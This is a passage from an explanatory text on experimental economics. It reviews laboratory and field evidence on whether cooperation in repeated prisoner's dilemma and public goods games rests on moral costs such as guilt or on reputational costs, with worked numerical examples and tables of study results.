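One possible source of a moral cost is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs. Someone who exploits a cooperator earns b while the partner gets −ℓ, a gap of b + ℓ. If each unit of advantage feels like a loss of 0.6, then at b = 3 and ℓ = 0.5 the moral cost is 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.1, just above the gain of 2 from defecting. The same dislike can lead a victim to pay for a report, because the report may reduce the cheat's later earnings. But this moral cost changes with the payoffs, so it need not be the constant m that modellers assume.

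Kamei and Nesterov found a similar pattern in their longer game. When reports were costly and stayed on file, cooperators reported 56 per cent of the defectors they met and 39 per cent of the cooperators. Defectors reported fewer than a fifth of either group. Charging one point for a report cut reporting from 78 to 28 per cent of choices. The motive to report is therefore common but rather weak, much like the small pleasure in punishing that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen assumed. It can support a large reputational cost only if reporting is cheap or each report lasts.

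### A known last round

A player with no moral motive should defect in the last round. Many experiments find that cooperation drops towards the end of a game, but the drop alone does not show that people were protecting their reputations. Someone with a strong conscience may also defect in the last round to avoid being exploited by a partner who has stopped cooperating.

Reuben and Suetens (2009), in *Revisiting Strategic versus Non-strategic Cooperation*, separated these reasons experimentally. Their 312 subjects played in fixed pairs, with one player moving first. In the main treatments, each player made one choice in case the round was the last and another in case the game continued. Second movers also chose separately for a partner who cooperated and a partner who defected. Their choices therefore show what they would do in the last round if they were certain that their partner had cooperated.

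| Group | Gain from exploiting a cooperator (b − 1) | Return cooperation only if the game continues | Return cooperation even in the last round | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern, high reward for cooperating | 1.25 | 31% | 23% | 28% |
| Tilburg | 1.57 | 33% | 6% | 44% |
| Northwestern, low reward for cooperating | 2.60 | 27% | 10% | 60% |

Around 30 per cent of second movers behaved as if their only cost of defecting was the loss of future cooperation. A smaller group behaved as if they also had a moral cost above b − 1. At Northwestern University, this second group more than doubled when the gain from exploitation fell from 2.60 to 1.25. Differences in moral costs between people would produce this increase, but Reuben and Suetens point out that random mistakes would too, because people are more likely to make mistakes when they lose less by them.

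The Tilburg students mostly studied economics or business, whereas the Northwestern sample excluded students of economics and related fields. This may be why so few people in Tilburg cooperated in the last round, even though the temptation to defect was only moderate.

The chance of another round was 60 per cent in Tilburg and 50 per cent at Northwestern. In all three groups this was too low, either slightly or clearly, to sustain cooperation between players known to be selfish. Players who protected their reputations must have either expected some partners to have motives besides self-interest or made mistakes. In a game like this, the reputational cost exists partly because some people have moral costs.

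Reuben and Suetens also worked out how much of the last-round drop came from expectations. In the Northwestern group with the higher reward, mutual cooperation fell from 25 to 10 per cent when both players switched to their last-round choices. It fell to 20 per cent if only the second movers switched, and to 15 per cent if only the first movers did, because many first movers expected a betrayal that their partners did not intend. An observer who attributed the whole drop to selfish motives would have misjudged those partners.

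Cooper and colleagues compared their single games with ten-round games between fixed partners. Thirty students each played two of the longer games, cooperating 52 per cent of the time in the first and 57 per cent in the second. In the tenth round of each, they cooperated in 14 of 60 choices overall (23 per cent), almost exactly the rate in the single games. Cooperation was therefore much higher in the longer games, but the increase disappeared when no rounds remained.

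A purely reputational explanation still has trouble explaining the earlier rounds. The best-known theory, by David Kreps and colleagues, assumes that each player thinks the partner might be a cooperative type, so selfish players imitate that type for a while. But a record of cooperation can improve a player's reputation only if some selfish players have already revealed themselves by defecting, as in the updating rule for clean records. In Cooper and colleagues' game, a selfish player will cooperate in the ninth round only if the chance that the partner is a cooperative type has reached about 31 per cent.

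When beliefs start low, many selfish players must therefore defect early. Cooper and colleagues calculated a path on which cooperation falls below 10 per cent by the fifth round, but actual cooperation stayed above 50 per cent until the ninth. They conclude that reputation alone can't explain the results, because selfish players would not cooperate in single games, and that altruism alone can't either, because the estimated number of altruists is too small to account for cooperation in the longer games.

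Reputation may not explain all of the increase in the longer games, either. In a single game, a person with a mild preference for cooperation may not cooperate for fear of meeting a defector. In a ten-round game, that person can cooperate once, see how the partner responds, and enjoy nine more rounds of cooperation if the partner cooperates too. Cooper and colleagues show that repetition can lead such people to cooperate even if no selfish player tries to build a reputation. Subtracting the single-game cooperation rate from the repeated-game rate therefore overstates the effect of reputation.

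Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, studied a game with a last round, after which expulsion no longer mattered. Ninety-six students in Bonn played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each round, every member received ten tokens and could put some into a common pool, which paid every member 0.6 for each token contributed. Members could then vote to expel someone for the rest of the game. An expelled player still received ten tokens each round but got nothing from the pool.

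If all six members contribute everything, each earns 36 tokens in a round. A member who keeps their ten tokens earns four more in that round, but an expelled member earns 26 fewer in each later round. Fear of expulsion is therefore a strong deterrent until the last round, when it should vanish. After the first few rounds, remaining members contributed more than 80 per cent of their tokens. Contributions then fell towards the end, as would be expected if members mainly feared expulsion.

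The voting was less selfish. Groups expelled four members in the last round, when expulsion could no longer affect anyone's earnings. Voting cost nothing, so even a very slight wish to punish would explain these expulsions.

### When the future matters less

Lowering the chance of another round directly reduces the reputational cost of defection. It also changes what human opponents expect from one another, which can affect moral players too. A programmed opponent avoids this complication. Duffy and Ochs describe an early experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan in which subjects played against a fixed program that punished defection. Cooperation rose with the chance of another round, although it stayed well below 100 per cent. Since the program did not change, the rise is good evidence that people respond to the prospect of future rounds itself.

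Duffy and Ochs report Pedro Dal Bó's finding that people playing with human partners cooperated less in games of known length than in open-ended games with the same expected length. This also fits a reputational cost, since players in a game of known length know when the last round will be.

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots, so defecting did not harm another player. Some subjects still had a persistent bias towards cooperation, which was related to non-cognitive traits. The cost of hurting a partner therefore cannot fully explain why people cooperate more than future payoffs justify, and some may simply cooperate out of habit.

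In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) varied the importance of the future while keeping the number of rounds fixed. Their subjects played two rounds with the same partner. The total stakes were fixed, but the share assigned to the second round varied. Andreoni and Samuelson assume that people get more satisfaction from cooperating when their partner is likely to cooperate, and that this satisfaction grows in proportion to the stakes.

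Scaling the stakes in a single game therefore does not change who cooperates. For example, suppose a quarter of people always want to cooperate, a quarter never do, and the rest have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. In equilibrium, half the population cooperates whether the game is played for one dollar or a hundred.

In a two-round game, moving stakes to the second round gives players another reason to cooperate in the first. They can show goodwill while risking little money, which can encourage their partner to cooperate when more is at stake. Andreoni and Samuelson predicted that first-round cooperation would rise with the second round's share of the stakes. They found that players earned most when the second round's stakes were between one and a half and two times those of the first. If the second round's share is too large, players risk so little by cooperating in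 the first that their partners learn little about their intentions.

### After a defection

If a player with a permanently bad reputation meets someone who cooperates anyway, a purely reputational cost gives the player no reason not to defect, but defecting would still cause the same guilt.

The ten-round games of Cooper and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. In the theory of Kreps and colleagues, a player who defects reveals that they are selfish, and both players defect from then on. Only three of the 30 pairs fit this theory. In the other 27, someone cooperated after an earlier defection or cooperated in the last round. There were only 14 cooperative choices in the last round, so in at least 13 of these pairs someone cooperated after a defection.

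This might be guilt, but it could also be an attempt to repair the relationship. Real partners sometimes forgive, so a player with a bad record may still gain by improving it. The same is true in Kamei and Nesterov's groups with permanent records. Under their most common reputation rule, one more cooperative act could bring a player's share of cooperative acts back up to the required half.

Maier-Rigaud and colleagues likewise found that members who received votes for expulsion but stayed in the group tended to contribute more in the next round. These members had a bad reputation but could still be expelled. A decisive test would give some players a permanently bad reputation and pair them with partners who were certain to cooperate. If those players still chose not to defect, it would be hard to attribute their choice to reputation.

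### What players expect of others

A change in expectations is the least reliable of the five tests, because it can change behaviour under either cost. The effect can be large. In each of three sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked the 14 subjects how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would cooperate themselves in a single game. Between 50 and 79 per cent of the subjects in each session gave a number, which averaged eight, and the rest said they would never cooperate.

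These answers allow a rough estimate of the moral cost. Let q be the share of others who cooperate. With b = 2 and ℓ = 1, a person with moral cost m is willing to cooperate if

q(m − 1) ≥ 1 − q, or m ≥ 1/q.

Someone who would cooperate only if at least eight of the 13 others did therefore has an m of about 1.6. Someone who would cooperate only if all 13 did has an m of 1, and anyone who would never cooperate has an m below 1.

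The subjects then played the repeated game with random partners and no records, and cooperated only 4.3 per cent of the time. At that rate, a person would need a moral cost of about 23 to cooperate. A moral cost of 1.6 had almost no effect on behaviour, although it would have been enough to deter exploitation in a more cooperative group. An experimenter who looked only at the later rounds might have concluded that very few subjects had a moral cost of defecting.

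The minimum numbers, combined with each subject's forecast for the round, also correctly predicted 84 per cent of the later choices of people who had given a number. People who had said they would never cooperate later defected 99 per cent of the time. Asking for conditional choices, as Duffy and Ochs did, and as Reuben and Suetens did, therefore reveals more about a moral cost than observing choices alone.

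### Evidence from markets

Outside the laboratory, both costs are usually present, and the available evidence mostly shows their combined strength. Suppose a supplier has promised to sell at a price of 1 and keeps the promise when another buyer offers 1.5. Breaking the promise would have cost the supplier at least 0.5 in lost business and guilt combined, but the supplier's choice does not show how much came from each.

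A sudden disruption can help a little in telling the two costs apart. The Kenyan rose exporters who favoured their long-standing clients during the political violence may have done so because they valued those relationships more or because they felt more loyal to those clients. Their behaviour shortly before a planned exit from the business would separate these explanations, because future orders would no longer matter to them.

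Online ratings change reputation more directly. Kamei and Putterman cite research by Dawn Gregg and Judy Scott, who found that eBay reviews were a major deterrent to fraud. They also cite Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser, who found that eBay users often left feedback without private benefit and suggested that many saw it as something like a civic duty. Here too, reputation restrains sellers partly because buyers have a mild moral motive to leave feedback.

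Long before eBay, medieval traders around the Mediterranean faced the same problem when they relied on agents overseas. *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019) discusses Avner Greif's historical work on a group of traders who agreed never to hire an agent who had cheated any of them. An agent who cheated a known cheat did not get a bad reputation for it. Duffy and Ochs think their results support the view that such trade needed institutions to make reputations public, since their subjects rarely cooperated with strangers without them.

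### Moral feelings as learned habits

A defender of the reputational account can reply that guilt may come from reputation. People who grow up where cheats lose their friends and customers may learn to dislike cheating, and still dislike it when nobody is watching. In that case, cooperation in a single anonymous game would not show that the moral cost had an origin separate from reputation.

The traders' rule suggests how such a feeling might develop. Gaudeul and colleagues model a large population in which each player decides whether to help another. Players see whether the other person helped their last partner and how that partner had behaved before. This gives four possible records, and because a rule sets whether to help for each record, there are 16 possible rules. Rules that earn higher payoffs become more common in the population.

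In every stable outcome with cooperation, several moral rules coexist. One of them is to help everyone except people who refused to help someone who had helped others. This rule closely resembles the traders' view that cheating a cheat is excusable. In the accompanying experiment, more than 75 per cent of participants used one of the four rules that the model allows in a cooperative equilibrium.

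This makes it plausible that moral judgements adapt to reputational pressure. It doesn't show that people keep following those judgements when the pressure disappears, because participants in the experiment still had records.

Duffy and Ochs tested a much quicker kind of learning. In two sessions, 14 subjects first played in fixed pairs and quickly reached a high level of cooperation. When the experimenters switched them to random partners, cooperation immediately fell sharply and soon approached zero. In two other sessions with the opposite order, cooperation rose immediately after the switch to fixed pairs. If an hour of successful cooperation had created a general habit, cooperation should have fallen more slowly after the switch to random partners.

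But this result provides little evidence about habits formed over years. It also doesn't prove that the subjects felt no guilt, since most people who would cooperate under the right conditions still defect when they expect others to defect.

Suppose, as a simple version of the habit theory, that the felt cost moves a fifth of the way towards the current reputational cost each period. A trader who has long faced a reputational cost of 9 moves to an anonymous market, where that cost is zero. After n periods, the felt cost is 9 × 0.8ⁿ. At b = 3, it stays above the gain of 2 for six periods and falls below it in the seventh. During those six periods the trader behaves as if the moral cost were fixed, although in the long run it depends entirely on reputation.

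An economist using such a model should derive m from the conditions in which people formed their habits, which may differ from those in the market under study. The theory also predicts that two communities with the same records today will behave differently if one of them acquired its records only recently. Without a testable prediction like this, habit could be used to explain any result, which is the complaint Stigler and Becker made about tastes.

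### A moral cost that grows with cooperation

In *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, Milchtaich and Weiss (2002) propose a different kind of change, in which people come to care about those who have cooperated with them. At first, each player cares only about their own payoff. After each round of unbroken cooperation, players give more weight to the group's average payoff. A single defection makes everyone selfish again.

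Consider two players with b = 3 and ℓ = 2. If one exploits the other, the average payoff is 0.5. Let s be the weight that remains on a player's own payoff after one round of cooperation, so that after t − 1 rounds it is s^(t−1). Defecting in round t then feels like a payoff of

0.5 + 2.5s^(t−1),

instead of 3. The difference, 2.5(1 − s^(t−1)), is the moral cost in round t. The next table uses s = 0.8 and a game of exactly nine rounds without discounting.

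| Round | Moral cost | Later cooperation lost by defecting | Total cost of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 4 | 5.48 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| 9 | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |

The total is always above the gain of 2 from defecting, so the players can cooperate throughout. Reputation, or more exactly the value of continuing the relationship, deters defection early on, and the moral cost deters it at the end. If the game had only eight rounds, the moral cost in the last round would be 1.98, which is less than the gain, so both players would defect in that round and therefore in every earlier one.

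Milchtaich and Weiss prove that in their model of growing concern for others, if the number of rounds is fixed, players who are willing to cooperate in the first and last rounds are also willing to cooperate in every round between. In general, cooperation might fail in the middle of a game, when the future has become less valuable and the moral cost is still small.

Unlike a fixed moral cost or a purely reputational one, this theory predicts that cooperation in a known last round should be more common between partners who have cooperated for a long time. Reuben and Suetens found no such trend in players' last-round choices. But their games lasted only between two and four rounds on average, and at s = 0.8 the moral cost in the fourth round is just 1.22.

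Cooper and colleagues used longer games of ten rounds, and players still cooperated in the last round about as often as in single games. This is evidence against the idea that partners generally come to care more about each other as they play. But it does not fairly test Milchtaich and Weiss's model, in which one defection returns the moral cost to zero, because many pairs had already stopped cooperating before the last round. A better test would include only pairs with no defections and vary how many rounds they had played together before learning that the next one would be the last.
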